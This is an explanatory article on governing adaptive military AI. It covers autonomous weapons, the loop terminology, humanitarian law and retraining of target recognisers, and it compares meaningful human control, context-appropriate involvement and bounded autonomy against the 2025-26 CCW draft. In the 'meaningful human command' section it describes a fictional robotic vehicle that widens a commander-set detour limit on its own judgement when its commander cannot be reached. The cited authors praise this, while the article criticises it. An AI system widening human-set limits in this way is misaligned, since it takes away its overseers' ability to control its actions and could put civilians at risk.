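# Bounded Autonomy and Context-Appropriate Human Involvement in Adaptive Military AI

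## Autonomous weapons, decision aids and systems that keep learning

Officials and researchers propose two safeguards for military systems built on artificial intelligence (AI). Bounded autonomy lets a machine act freely within limits that people set beforehand and the machine cannot widen. Context-appropriate human involvement means that the amount, timing and kind of human judgement should depend on the system, the task and the surroundings. Both safeguards are harder to apply to adaptive systems, whose behaviour changes after a military authority has approved them. These systems include weapons that find and attack targets on their own and programs that advise the people who choose targets.

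### Who picks the target

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages (attacks) targets without human intervention in those tasks. States have no agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), but UN negotiators work from similar wording, and the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, also uses it.

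One example is Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition from the early 1990s. A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area, searches for a target and dives onto it. A crew launches Harpy towards an area, where it flies a search pattern. When its sensor picks up a radar signal that fits a stored description, it attacks the transmitter. Harpy arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. In *Bounded Autonomy*, the closing chapter of a 2024 book on military AI, the Dutch psychologist Schraagen writes that the crucial difference from a guided missile is how much the crew knows about the target. The crew of a guided missile must know the specific target, while the crew of a loitering munition of this kind knows only the class of target and the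 general area. He adds that in both cases people program the description that the target has to fit.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which has a mandate to promote the law of armed conflict, concludes that the user of such a weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when and where.

A weapon can be autonomous without AI. Phalanx and Goalkeeper, automatic guns that protect warships against incoming missiles, date from the 1970s. Sailors switch them on and set minimum and maximum values for features such as a target's speed and angle of approach, and the guns fire at anything within those limits. Schraagen points out that this includes friendly targets. Better recognition software might help the guns distinguish friendly targets from enemy ones, but it would not make them more autonomous.

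With a remotely piloted weapon, the choice of target stays with a person throughout. The most common examples today are the first-person-view drones used in the war in Ukraine, small aircraft that a pilot steers through a live video link. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), one strike takes three to six people: a pilot for each drone, someone watching the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer for the explosive charge, and a commander who decides whether to attack. If jamming or terrain breaks the link, most of these drones fall or drift off course, which is one of the main military arguments for letting the weapon complete the attack without a pilot.

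Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, flew largely under a pilot's control, but if the link to the pilot failed, they could keep chasing a target the pilot had already selected. The Pentagon calls this kind of weapon semi-autonomous because a person still selects the target.

It is hard to establish how far anyone has gone beyond this in the current war, because outsiders can examine a drone's wreckage but seldom see how its operators used it. Just Security relays a Ukrainian intelligence claim that Russia's V2U drone, in use since February 2025, can find, select and attack targets without an operator. The CSIS paper states in one passage that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that the V2U only comes closest, but later states that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems".

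A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or courses of action and formally leaves the decision to a person. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* lists its possible functions as proposing targets, estimating the civilian damage to expect from a strike, and suggesting a plan. The US armed forces use one called the Maven Smart System, which was built for intelligence and targeting. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense made it a formal, permanently funded programme. Maven is not itself a weapon, and an officer can stop a suggestion from going further by rejecting it.

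The CSIS paper argues that this distinction will not hold. It contends that software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets to drones and times the strikes is selecting and engaging targets in the directive's sense whenever it runs without an operator's approval, so the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover it. The argument is persuasive about where the decision happens, but it does not make every targeting program a weapon, because a person who really weighs a program's output still makes the selection. Whether people do weigh it has to be established for each headquarters. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, compares the risks of the two kinds of system, their legal treatment and the policy responses to them.

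### In, on and out of the loop

Much public discussion sorts these systems by a person's place in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. The image comes from control engineering, and a 1965 review for NASA already divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. For weapons there are now three phrases, which the Congressional Research Service matches to the Pentagon's categories:

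- In the loop: the weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. This is the semi-autonomous weapon.
- On the loop: the weapon selects and attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. This is the supervised autonomous weapon.
- Out of the loop: the weapon selects and attacks with no further human input.

Under the directive's wording a supervised weapon still counts as autonomous. An override button does not change who selected the target.

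The phrases "in the loop" and "out of the loop" are convenient but misleading, partly because whether a human is in the loop depends on what the loop is taken to include. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) uses the example of the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile. A pilot picks an enemy aircraft and fires, and the missile then works out its own course to intercept. For the same missile, the human is out of the loop if the loop covers only the steering, but in it if the loop covers the decision to fire.

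A label can also describe the rules for using a weapon more than the weapon itself. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drone with an "operator on the loop", since the drone can carry out a whole mission under supervision. But in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive said that an operator makes the final call on each target, which would put the operator in the loop. An order or a changed setting could move the aircraft from one category to the other.

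More seriously, phrases such as "in the loop" set no standard for what the person contributes. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, wants his department to stop using them. "In the loop" can describe someone who understands the information and can change the result, but also someone who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on. His example is C-RAM, an army gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, but has so little time that a former operator described the job as just pressing the button that authorises the weapon to track and destroy. DiNapoli contrasts this with the demand by Peter Asaro, a professor at the New School, that a lethal decision needs a trained, informed and accountable human with enough time to deliberate. C-RAM's operator may have the training but lacks the time, which the phrase "in the loop" does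 not indicate.

"On the loop" is no safer a description. In *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"*, Leins cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a missile alarm to be false and did not report it as an attack. Petrov was able to stop and question the alarm, but she argues that someone supervising a running system will almost certainly lack the means to do the same.

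The image of a human in the loop also leaves out everyone who acted before the operator sat down. In August 2017 the American destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. Humans were in the loop throughout, yet control of the steering had moved from one station to another without the crew intending it. DiNapoli concludes that design and testing deserve as much attention as the person at the controls. This lesson has more force for software that learns, because the people who choose the training images shape every later recommendation.

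DiNapoli concedes that "the loop" can describe a single, isolated decision. But as a rule for governing weapons, it has little official standing, even in the United States, which uses the term most. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the directive was revised in 2023, observed that "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy. DiNapoli finds that "the loop" does not appear there either, three years after the revision.

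### Three legal duties, and whom they bind

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, including the use of AI. The ICRC lists distinction, proportionality and precautions among the rules that any use of force must satisfy.

The principle of distinction requires those who fight to distinguish combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. A tank is ordinarily a military objective, but an armoured ambulance is not, even though it can resemble other armoured vehicles from above.

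Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian property would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. The law gives no formula for weighing harm against advantage. A bridge may have great military value on the morning of an offensive and almost none a week later, so even an accurate count of the people near it cannot settle whether an attack would be lawful.

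Precautions in attack are the feasible steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. Commanders must check that the target is what they believe it to be, choose weapons and timing that reduce harm, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it would break either of the other rules.

All three bind states and the people who fight for them. A machine has no legal duties. The ICRC told the UN that machines may carry out technical tasks, but the humans who use a system must comply with the law and remain accountable for judging whether an attack is lawful. *Target profiles* (2020), by Article 36, a British group that works on weapons law, lists among the points of broad agreement in the UN talks that the law addresses people, and that people must therefore apply it.

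The agreement leaves a problem of timing. The crew of a remotely piloted drone can apply the three duties to the vehicle on their screen seconds before the strike, but the people who launch a Harpy have to apply them at launch, to every strike the weapon might make before it runs out of fuel. They can do this only if they know fairly well how the weapon will behave, so it matters a great deal whether its software stays the same.

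### Training, freezing and changing a model

A target recogniser is software that takes an image and outputs a label with a score, such as "armoured vehicle, 0.91". Engineers train it on a large set of images, on which people have marked where each object is and what it is, instead of writing rules for it. The recogniser is usually a neural network, a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. At first the parameters are more or less random, and so are the labels the network outputs. A training program runs an image through the network, measures how far the output is from the human label, works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this over the whole collection many times, until the error is low. The engineers then test the network on labelled images that they kept out of the training.

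The result is a *model*, which consists of the calculation and its final parameters. Someone still has to decide how high a score must be before the system treats an object as a target. A higher threshold makes the system miss more tanks but mistake fewer tractors for targets.

Schraagen's introduction to *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (2024) describes two weaknesses of such networks. They have tens of millions of parameters, so no human can follow how an image led to a label. They can also be brittle, and small changes to an image may produce a wrong answer. The people who approve a recogniser therefore rely heavily on its test results, because they would learn almost nothing from reading its parameters.

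Engineers *freeze* a model when they stop changing its parameters. With the same settings, a frozen recogniser gives the same output for the same image today and next year, so test results for that version still apply in the field, but only to images like those in the test. Tanks can look different if the enemy paints them or welds cages onto them, or if snow falls. Schraagen quotes Jon Lindsay of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who argues that AI depends on plentiful data and stable judgements, and that war destroys both. A frozen model does not adjust to such changes, so its error rate can rise.

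This is why people want models to keep changing. The simplest way is to retrain the model. Engineers add new images to the training data, run the training program again and replace the old version with the new one. A system may also adjust its own parameters during use, or keep them fixed and draw on a growing store of context. A programmer who fixes a fault in ordinary software can point to the changed lines, but retraining may shift every parameter slightly. A model that gets better at identifying snow-covered tanks can also start making a mistake about something else, which is found only if someone tests for it. According to the Congressional Research Service, US policy requires a weapon changed in this way to go through testing and evaluation again, to confirm that it has kept its safety features and still works as intended.

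### An invented example

The following weapon is invented. It resembles real ones, but no army fields it under this description.

An army has a loitering munition with a camera, one warhead and a target recogniser. After testing the first version of the recogniser, the army cleared the weapon for use against armoured vehicles only. For each flight, a commander sets the *mission parameters*, which here are the target type (armoured vehicles), the search area (a 5 km by 5 km square) and the search time (30 minutes). An operator launches the munition, which flies to the square and starts searching. The recogniser scores what the camera picks up, and the munition dives onto the first object whose score passes the threshold, without anyone approving that object beforehand.

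This makes it an autonomous weapon. Directive 3000.09 allows a semi-autonomous weapon to attack a specific group that an operator has selected, such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks". According to Just Security, those words are probably too narrow to cover "any armored vehicle". If the commander had sent the munition after one formation that a scout drone had seen 20 minutes earlier, it would be less clear whether the weapon was autonomous or semi-autonomous, because the formation might have scattered before the munition arrived.

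Every week a team at a rear base collects new imagery from the front, labels it, retrains the recogniser and loads the new version onto the munitions in store. The recogniser does not change during flight. Two munitions launched a week apart therefore have the same casing and orders but different recognisers, and the army tested only the first version before it cleared the weapon.

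## What meaningful human control, context-appropriate involvement and bounded autonomy each ask for

Campaigners, officials and researchers have proposed three standards that could be used to decide whether the army may keep using the invented munition: meaningful human control, context-appropriate involvement and bounded autonomy. Meaningful human control, the oldest, requires that people keep substantive and not merely nominal control over each use of force.

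### Control over individual attacks

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) responded to British policy on autonomous weapons. The group had called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots a year earlier, and the paper made that ban part of a wider demand for a positive obligation in international law to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control. Such an obligation applies to any weapon, however its maker describes it, while a ban covers only the weapons that fit its definition.

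In a House of Commons debate in June 2013, a British minister repeated the assurance that the operation of weapons would "always" be under human control (Parallel Parliament, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013). The minister added that some defensive systems could run automatically, but that a person always set the parameters. Article 36 (2015) accepted this as a start, but told members of Parliament that control must be meaningful, which requires more than a person pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction.

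As the phrase spread, people dropped the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out that the shortened version could mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions (selecting and attacking targets), or over individual attacks. The choice matters for the invented munition. The commander who sets where and how long it searches controls the weapon in an obvious sense, but control over the individual attack is much less clear, since nobody knows at launch which vehicle the munition will hit, or whether it will find one.

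In a 2015 primer, the American defence analysts Horowitz and Scharre gave meaningful human control three components. The people who use a weapon must make informed and conscious decisions. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to be sure that the attack is lawful. Designers, testers and trainers must have prepared both the weapon and its crew for effective control.

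Later definitions tend to require more. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) summarises four common elements. Three are close to the 2015 list: training and clear information, predictable behaviour that testers have confirmed, and accountability over the weapon's whole life. The fourth is a way to intervene while the weapon is running, with enough time to use it. The first version of the munition might satisfy Horowitz and Scharre but would fail this fourth requirement, because nobody can call it back after launch. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) still finds no universally accepted definition and notes that the concept is not part of existing IHL.

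### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) blame this confusion on the lack of a theory of control. They base their own theory on the philosophical literature on free will, where "control" means whatever makes a person responsible for an action.

Some philosophers think that responsibility requires a special human power to act outside the ordinary chain of causes. Machines lack this power, so on this view, handing a decision to one might mean that nobody is responsible for it. Others think that nobody is ever responsible for anything. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes. Older compatibilists thought people were responsible for an action if it came from their own desires. But someone acting under a serious mental disorder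 can meet that condition, and few would hold them responsible. Present-day compatibilists therefore require a capacity for rational control.

As Liu and Xu explain, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 theory of "guidance control" has two requirements. The process that produces an action must respond to reasons, so that a strong reason against acting could have stopped the action. The process must also be the person's own.

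Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt the two parts to actions that people carry out through machines:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- Tracing: it is always possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation, who had a proper understanding of it.

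They present both conditions as necessary for meaningful human control, though meeting both might not be enough.

Neither condition includes an operator at a screen. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, like DiNapoli, do not count a person's presence in the loop as control. They add that someone may influence part of the process but not the part that matters morally. Even a person with real influence may be unable to respond properly under the circumstances, or may not understand what the system can do. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Convicting an operator who lacked these would be unfair and difficult.

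Scholars had disagreed about where control should lie. One thought that NATO's existing targeting procedures were enough, while others, including Asaro, insisted that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The Delft account favours neither side, because a careful planning process could meet both conditions while a hurried operator could fail them.

With its first, tested recogniser, the munition fails the tracking condition when considered alone. The commander has reasons to attack armoured vehicles, but also reasons to spare some, such as an armoured ambulance, a tank whose crew is surrendering, or a tank parked against an occupied house. A red cross on a roof affects the recogniser only if it changes the score, and the same is true of the people in the house. The munition might still pass when considered together with the people who send it. If scouts have just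 found the square empty of civilians and ambulances, the commander's choice of that square protects them in a way the recogniser cannot, for as long as the square stays empty of them.

The tracing condition seems better satisfied at this stage. Testers measured how often the recogniser mistakes a tractor for a tank, the army taught the commander what the results mean, and the commander launched the weapon with that knowledge. If the weapon hits a tractor, an investigator can find a person who understood and accepted this risk.

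Now suppose the munition carries the sixth weekly version, and the new training images include correctly labelled armoured ambulances. The recogniser may now give ambulances a low score, which would improve tracking. Tracing still gets worse, because the team at the rear base that knows the images doesn't know the mission, and the commander, who does, has test results only for the first version. The investigator could still find a name for every step in the records, but might not find anyone who understood what this version would do.

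So retraining can bring a weapon closer to meeting one condition but further from meeting the other. An army that reports only improved recognition has not shown that the weapon is under meaningful human control.

The philosopher Eggert objects that a weapon under perfect control can still do terrible things, because people are capable of extreme cruelty and control does nothing to prevent it. A dictator could programme a weapon to kill civilians, and it would obey exactly. In the closing chapter of the same book, Schraagen replies that control usually involves many people, which makes it harder for one malevolent person to direct everything, at least where the armed forces answer to an elected government. But this reply is about institutions, and the dictator's weapon could still faithfully carry out its user's intentions.

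### Involvement over a system's whole life

In a June 2022 policy paper, the British Ministry of Defence opposed systems that would operate "without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". The government's 2013 assurance had concerned the operation of weapons, whereas the new wording covers their whole lifecycle and replaces "control" with the looser "involvement". The ministry also wrote that the level of control would vary with the context and each system's capabilities, but that the ability to exercise human judgement over outcomes was essential.

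Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, quote these passages and try to turn them into something that engineers and officers can use. They work at the ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), although their paper is research and does not state British policy. They start from a NATO research group's description of human control, which is the ability to make informed choices in time to influence a system, either to get an effect or to prevent one. An earlier NATO team had divided this ability into six dimensions:

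- how freely the user can choose among the possible courses of action
- how far the user can change what the system does, either live or by setting bounds in advance
- whether there is time to take in the information, decide and act
- how well the user understands the situation
- how well the user understands the state of the system and the basis of its recommendations
- how well the user can predict what it will do in different circumstances.

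Each is a matter of degree. The munition's commander can set bounds before launch but can't change anything afterwards. Each untested version of the recogniser also makes the munition's behaviour harder to predict, even if the rest of the mission stays the same.

Much of this control has to come before the fighting, because live supervision often fails. Even with a working link, an incoming missile may leave no time to intervene, and one person may have more machines to watch or more information to absorb than anyone could manage. Commanders can still decide beforehand where, when and for how long to use a system, and on what conditions it must abort. Boardman and McNeish also include the people who write the requirements, choose the training data, run the tests and train the crews. They include the debrief after a mission as well, which they consider particularly important when a model has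 been retrained.

The British wording's main advantage for adaptive systems is that it includes the labelling team at the rear base in the human involvement, so someone can ask whether the team's work is good enough. Article 36's formula focuses on the attack, which happens after the weekly retraining is over.

A long list of participants can hide the fact that none of them could have changed the outcome. Boardman and McNeish call this nominal control. An organisation may include a person mainly to satisfy a policy, or to serve as a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they had little power over. Their six dimensions are meant to expose such cases, but someone still has to decide how much of each is enough. In their draft requirements, a system shall provide "sufficient time" for a trained person to understand the situation, predict the system's behaviour and decide.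 They put the phrase in brackets to show that each project must define its own measurable criterion.

### Autonomy that is always limited

Schraagen starts from the machine and bases his approach on the economist Herbert Simon's theory of bounded rationality. Classical economics assumed that people face a fixed set of options, know the odds of every outcome and pick the best option. Simon objected that the human mind is far too limited for this. He argued that people build a simplified model of their situation and settle for an option that is good enough, so their behavior is rational only in relation to that model.

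Schraagen argues that machines are autonomous in the same limited way. He cites a demanding definition from the researcher Kaber, which requires an autonomous agent to keep functioning in its environment, perform without help, and set its own goals and strategy. No current weapon does all three. The Phalanx gun can operate at sea and fire without assistance, but it does not choose its mission, so Kaber would call it automated. Schraagen prefers a looser definition, in which a weapon with bounded autonomy performs a limited set of functions for a limited time, depends on parameters that people have given it, and pursues goals that they chose. He concludes that every current autonomous weapon has bounded autonomy.

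He then distinguishes "platform autonomy", the machine's capacity to select and attack targets, from "mission autonomy", which covers what the machine should do and within which constraints. The term "mission autonomy" is confusing because this autonomy belongs to people, often hundreds of them in a targeting process that may take months. Their decisions about the mission set the platform's boundaries. Schraagen therefore thinks supporters of meaningful human control need not ask for a ban, because people exercise control before activation and the machine then acts within the limits they set.

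Eggert objects that control before activation hardly shows that nobody needs control afterwards. People may program a weapon to attack enemy combatants, but the weapon later selects the individuals, and it may be unclear why it selected one person rather than another. Schraagen answers with the example of Harpy, which he sees no reason to control in flight unless one distrusts its criteria or its testing. If a weapon selected targets contrary to its instructions, he argues, the testers should have discovered this, and commanders would not accept the weapon.

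That answer is reasonable for a weapon that looks for a stored radar signal. It is much weaker for the invented munition, because the recogniser it now uses is not the one that was tested. Schraagen himself rejects weapons that would change their own rules without human intervention, because commanders could not predict or trust them. His objection does not strictly apply to the munition, since people retrain it and it does not learn in flight. But a commander who receives a new version every Monday, with no new test results, would have much the same difficulty predicting or trusting it.

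Another difficulty with the analogy is that Simon's bounds are limits of ability, whereas a safeguard limits what a machine may do. A recogniser that fails in snow has limited ability, but nobody has restrained it. The munition can stay inside the square and the half hour that the commander allowed and still dive onto a snow-covered tractor that its recogniser misclassifies as a tank. Schraagen is right that all machines are limited, but this alone does not show that they are under control. As a standard, bounded autonomy has to rest on the limits that people impose. Those people also need to know where the machine's competence ends, which changes when the machine is retrained.

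The table compares the three standards as their supporters describe them.

| | Meaningful human control | Context-appropriate involvement | Bounded autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people control | Each attack; in the philosophical version, the conduct of the whole system | The system's effects, through all the decisions that shape them | What the machine may do |
| When | Around each attack; in the philosophical version, from design to use | From the first requirements to the debrief | Mostly before activation |
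| Who | The people who use the weapon; in the philosophical version, at least one person in the chain who understands it | Lawmakers, designers, testers, trainers, commanders and operators | Designers, planners and commanders |
| What counts as failure | A person only presses the button, or nobody understood what the system would do | People take part but lack the time, knowledge or power to change anything | The machine acts outside its limits or sets its own goals |
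| Fixed minimum | Yes, for every attack, though its content is in dispute | Human judgement over outcomes, with no set amount | Some limits must exist, but nothing fixes how tight |

### Who decides what is appropriate

The main objection to context-appropriate involvement is that each state can decide for itself how much human involvement is enough. Of two armies with the same munition, one might require an operator to confirm every target near houses. The other might only confine the munition to a map square and a time limit, reasoning that the context permits nothing more because the enemy jams communications and moves fast. Both can claim to follow the standard. Boardman and McNeish include time pressure and the nature of the threat among the factors that shape involvement, alongside the risks of the system's behaviour. A ministry that is losing a war could therefore require less human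 involvement and describe the change as a response to context.

Defenders of the standard reply that no single threshold would work. A strict one might require a person to have a full picture of the target area and be able to stop every attack, which a ship's crew could not do in the seconds they have to deal with an incoming missile. Crootof, a legal scholar whose argument Schraagen adopts, warns that so strict a reading would exclude automatic ship defences and whole classes of precision-guided weapons, and that more civilians might die as a result.

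A standard of human control low enough for the ship's gun to meet is too low for some other settings. The Dutch government has argued that commanders can exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. That may be enough for an attack on a depot at a known location. In a town, however, people can walk into the search area after launch, and commanders cannot account for them in advance.

The reply shows that human involvement has to vary, but it does little to settle who decides how it varies, which was the objection. Speed limits also vary from road to road, but drivers do not set them. Crootof suggests using distinction, proportionality and precautions as a floor when interpreting meaningful human control. That is sensible, but these duties already bind states, and the remaining dispute is about how much human judgement it takes to fulfil them with a weapon that chooses its own targets.

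Amoroso and Tamburrini, an international lawyer and a philosopher, propose a middle way in which states would agree on the variations together. They adapt a scale of five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
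4. A program selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks on the basis of goals that people set when they planned or activated the mission.

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default for every weapon. States could agree on exceptions through rules that link the level of control to the mission, the surroundings and how the system works. Level 4 might be acceptable for weapons that only defend against objects such as incoming missiles. Level 3 might be enough for targets that people picked during planning, or in places without civilians, such as the high seas. Learned decision-making and loitering are reasons for more control because they make a weapon harder to predict.

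The munition operates at level 5, which Amoroso and Tamburrini reject unless the area and time are so narrow that the choice of target can reliably be traced to a person. They would not make an exception even for Brimstone, an existing British missile, when it searches for targets inside a box drawn by its operator. Brimstone has a better claim to an exception because it cannot loiter, so the operator has to believe beforehand that there are targets in the box. A munition that searches 25 square kilometres for half an hour would be unlikely to qualify.

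Both sides can cite Brimstone's history. An earlier version worked only in its autonomous mode, which was incompatible with the British rules for using force in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a modification that let a person select the target by laser. Britain judged the context for itself and chose the stricter option. However, the objectors worry because that decision does not prevent it from writing different rules for the next war.

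The middle way answers the objection better than the British wording does, but it is much harder to put in place because it needs agreement among states, some of which do not want binding rules at all. If the default took effect before the exceptions, it would forbid ship defences that navies have relied on for decades, and the states that use them would probably refuse to sign. Exceptions would also have to account for retraining, because a rule that states negotiate for a weapon with known behaviour may not suit the same weapon a year later.

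### From control to command

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace control with "meaningful human command". They build on mission command, a philosophy that many Western armed forces profess. A superior states the purpose of a mission, the result to reach and the risk to accept, and leaves the subordinate to work out how. Under their proposal, a commander would likewise give a machine an intent and let it act on its own within that intent. The machine could even divide the task and delegate parts to other machines.

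The term "advance control directive" comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who modelled it on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want in case they later cannot decide. Devitt's directive would likewise set out well-bounded actions for a range of situations. The 2026 version leaves the machine more room to interpret.

The case for the change is partly practical, because constant supervision requires a communications link that the enemy will attack and slows the machine to its supervisor's speed. Armed forces also assign responsibility through command, so the proposal would use an existing structure. These arguments apply to meaningful human control as Hepworth and colleagues define it, which is direct oversight with the power to intervene, but not to tracking and tracing, which require neither a permanent link nor a supervisor.

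They also argue that the fear of a "responsibility gap" is misplaced, because people always make the decisions that lead to a system's deployment. But tracing requires that at least one of those people understood what the system would do. The sixth version of the munition has a complete chain of decisions, but nobody in that chain understood what it would do.

Their own fictional example illustrates the risk. A robotic ground vehicle is carrying an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses a partly covered route and orders the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, but it fails because the vehicle is in a dead zone. The vehicle then relaxes the limit and takes the detour, because the commander's intent was to save the soldier's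 life. The commander learns of this partway through the detour and approves. Hepworth and colleagues regard this as a success, showing the kind of initiative one would expect from a human subordinate.

Under bounded autonomy, the vehicle failed because it widened a limit that a person had set, and did so when that person could not be reached, even though few people would want it to wait by the tree. The same reasoning would be alarming in the invented munition. Suppose the munition finds nothing in its square, while tanks are moving through a village just outside. If the commander's intent was to stop the tanks, a munition allowed to relax its limits to serve that intent could follow them into the village.

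Commanders give human subordinates this latitude because of mutual trust, which Hepworth and colleagues accept does not carry over to machines. They would rely instead on confidence in the machine's performance, which in their story comes from training, evaluation and certification in the months before the operation. They aim to shape the machine's choices through constraints and preferences rather than predict every action. With a recogniser that changes every week, the army would have to renew that confidence just as often.

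## What the rules require as of December 2026

No treaty requires meaningful human control, context-appropriate involvement or bounded autonomy by name. An army deciding whether it may keep using the invented munition has to start from IHL and its own government's policy. It can also consult a text that diplomats agreed in Geneva in September 2026, which comes closest to a common international standard but creates no new legal obligations.

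The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) wrote the text. The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. In 2023 those states asked it for "a set of elements of an instrument", meaning material for a future agreement, without deciding whether that agreement would be a treaty. The group works by consensus. A Korean participant explains in OhmyNews that nobody votes, and a text passes if no state openly objects. Because a single objection can block a text, delegates spent days on the order of a few words.

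### The draft of December 2025

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is the group's working draft as it stood on 18 December 2025. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still fits this description if a person has set the parameters of its targets beforehand, so the invented munition fits it even though a commander has told it to look for armoured vehicles.

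The draft contains both prohibitions and recommended measures. One prohibition, especially important for adaptive systems, bars states from using a weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as IHL requires in the circumstances. An army that does not know how often the current version of its recogniser confuses tractors with tanks would find it hard to show that it can anticipate what the munition will hit.

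Under the draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is necessary to keep a weapon's use and effects within the law. States "should" ensure it through five measures, lettered A to E. The words "inter alia" (among other things) allow for other measures and make it unclear whether a state has to take all five. According to OhmyNews, South Korea interpreted the safeguards at the September session as examples that a state could choose from as its circumstances allowed.

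Under Measure A, states should operate the weapon within a responsible chain of command and control that gives due regard to ethical considerations. A human in that chain should assess the legal obligations, particularly as they relate to the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. The munition's commander belongs to such a chain, but the team that labels images and retrains the recogniser may not, even though its choices affect which vehicles the munition attacks. An army could close this gap by making a named officer answerable for each new version.

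Measure B limits the scale of an operation. The people responsible for using the weapon should be able to anticipate and control its effects adequately, and the draft lists four things they can restrict:

- the types of targets
- the duration
- the geographical scope
- the number of engagements the weapon can undertake autonomously.

The munition has a limit under every heading. It can attack only armoured vehicles, search for up to 30 minutes, cover up to 25 square kilometres and, because it carries one warhead, make a single engagement. The draft treats these limits as ways of making the effects foreseeable, so a commander could set all four and still fail the measure if nobody had tested the recogniser or if refugees were crossing the area. The draft does not set a maximum area or search time.

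Measure C is the only one that mentions machine learning. It says states should ensure that mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention", including through machine learning in real time. A munition that found nothing in its square and extended its own search into the next one would clearly break this rule. Smaller changes are harder to judge. The robotic vehicle in the story by Hepworth and colleagues relaxed the limit on its detour from 5% to 7%. If a weapon made a similar change, its owners could argue that the change was not significant, and the draft contains no test for deciding whether it was.

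Weekly retraining does not break the rule, because people retrain the recogniser and the commander's parameters stay the same. The army could therefore comply with measure C even if the range of objects that the munition treats as armoured vehicles changed each week.

Learning in flight is a harder case. Suppose the recogniser adjusted itself during the search and began to accept delivery vans as targets. On a narrow reading, the system has modified nothing, because the target in the order would still be "armoured vehicles". On a wider reading, the parameter is the set of things the weapon will actually attack, which the system has changed. The wider reading fits the reference to machine learning better, because a recogniser that learns is far more likely to change what it recognises than to move a boundary on a map.

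Under measure D, states should ensure that they can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "or", a timer that destroys the munition after half an hour could be enough, even though nobody can call the munition back after launch.

Measure E limits the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects" to reduce the likelihood of harm to civilians. Taken literally, those words would rule out attacks on people, including enemy soldiers. States probably did not intend this, because they never agreed to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

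The provision that does apply to weekly retraining is in the draft's part on the weapon's life cycle. States should review any further development or modification of an existing weapon for compliance with IHL if it significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or the weapon's anticipated effects. A new recogniser fits that description well, but an army can learn whether the impact is significant only by testing it, so an army that skips the tests can claim that it had no reason to hold a review. The same part recommends realistic testing, training for commanders and operators, and measures against bias in data sets and against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

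### How the text changed in September 2026

The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revised draft on 3 September, and delegations spent most of the next day in closed talks. That evening he proposed to "stop the clock", which let the group adopt its report under the date of 4 September although the talks ran into the early hours of 5 September. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

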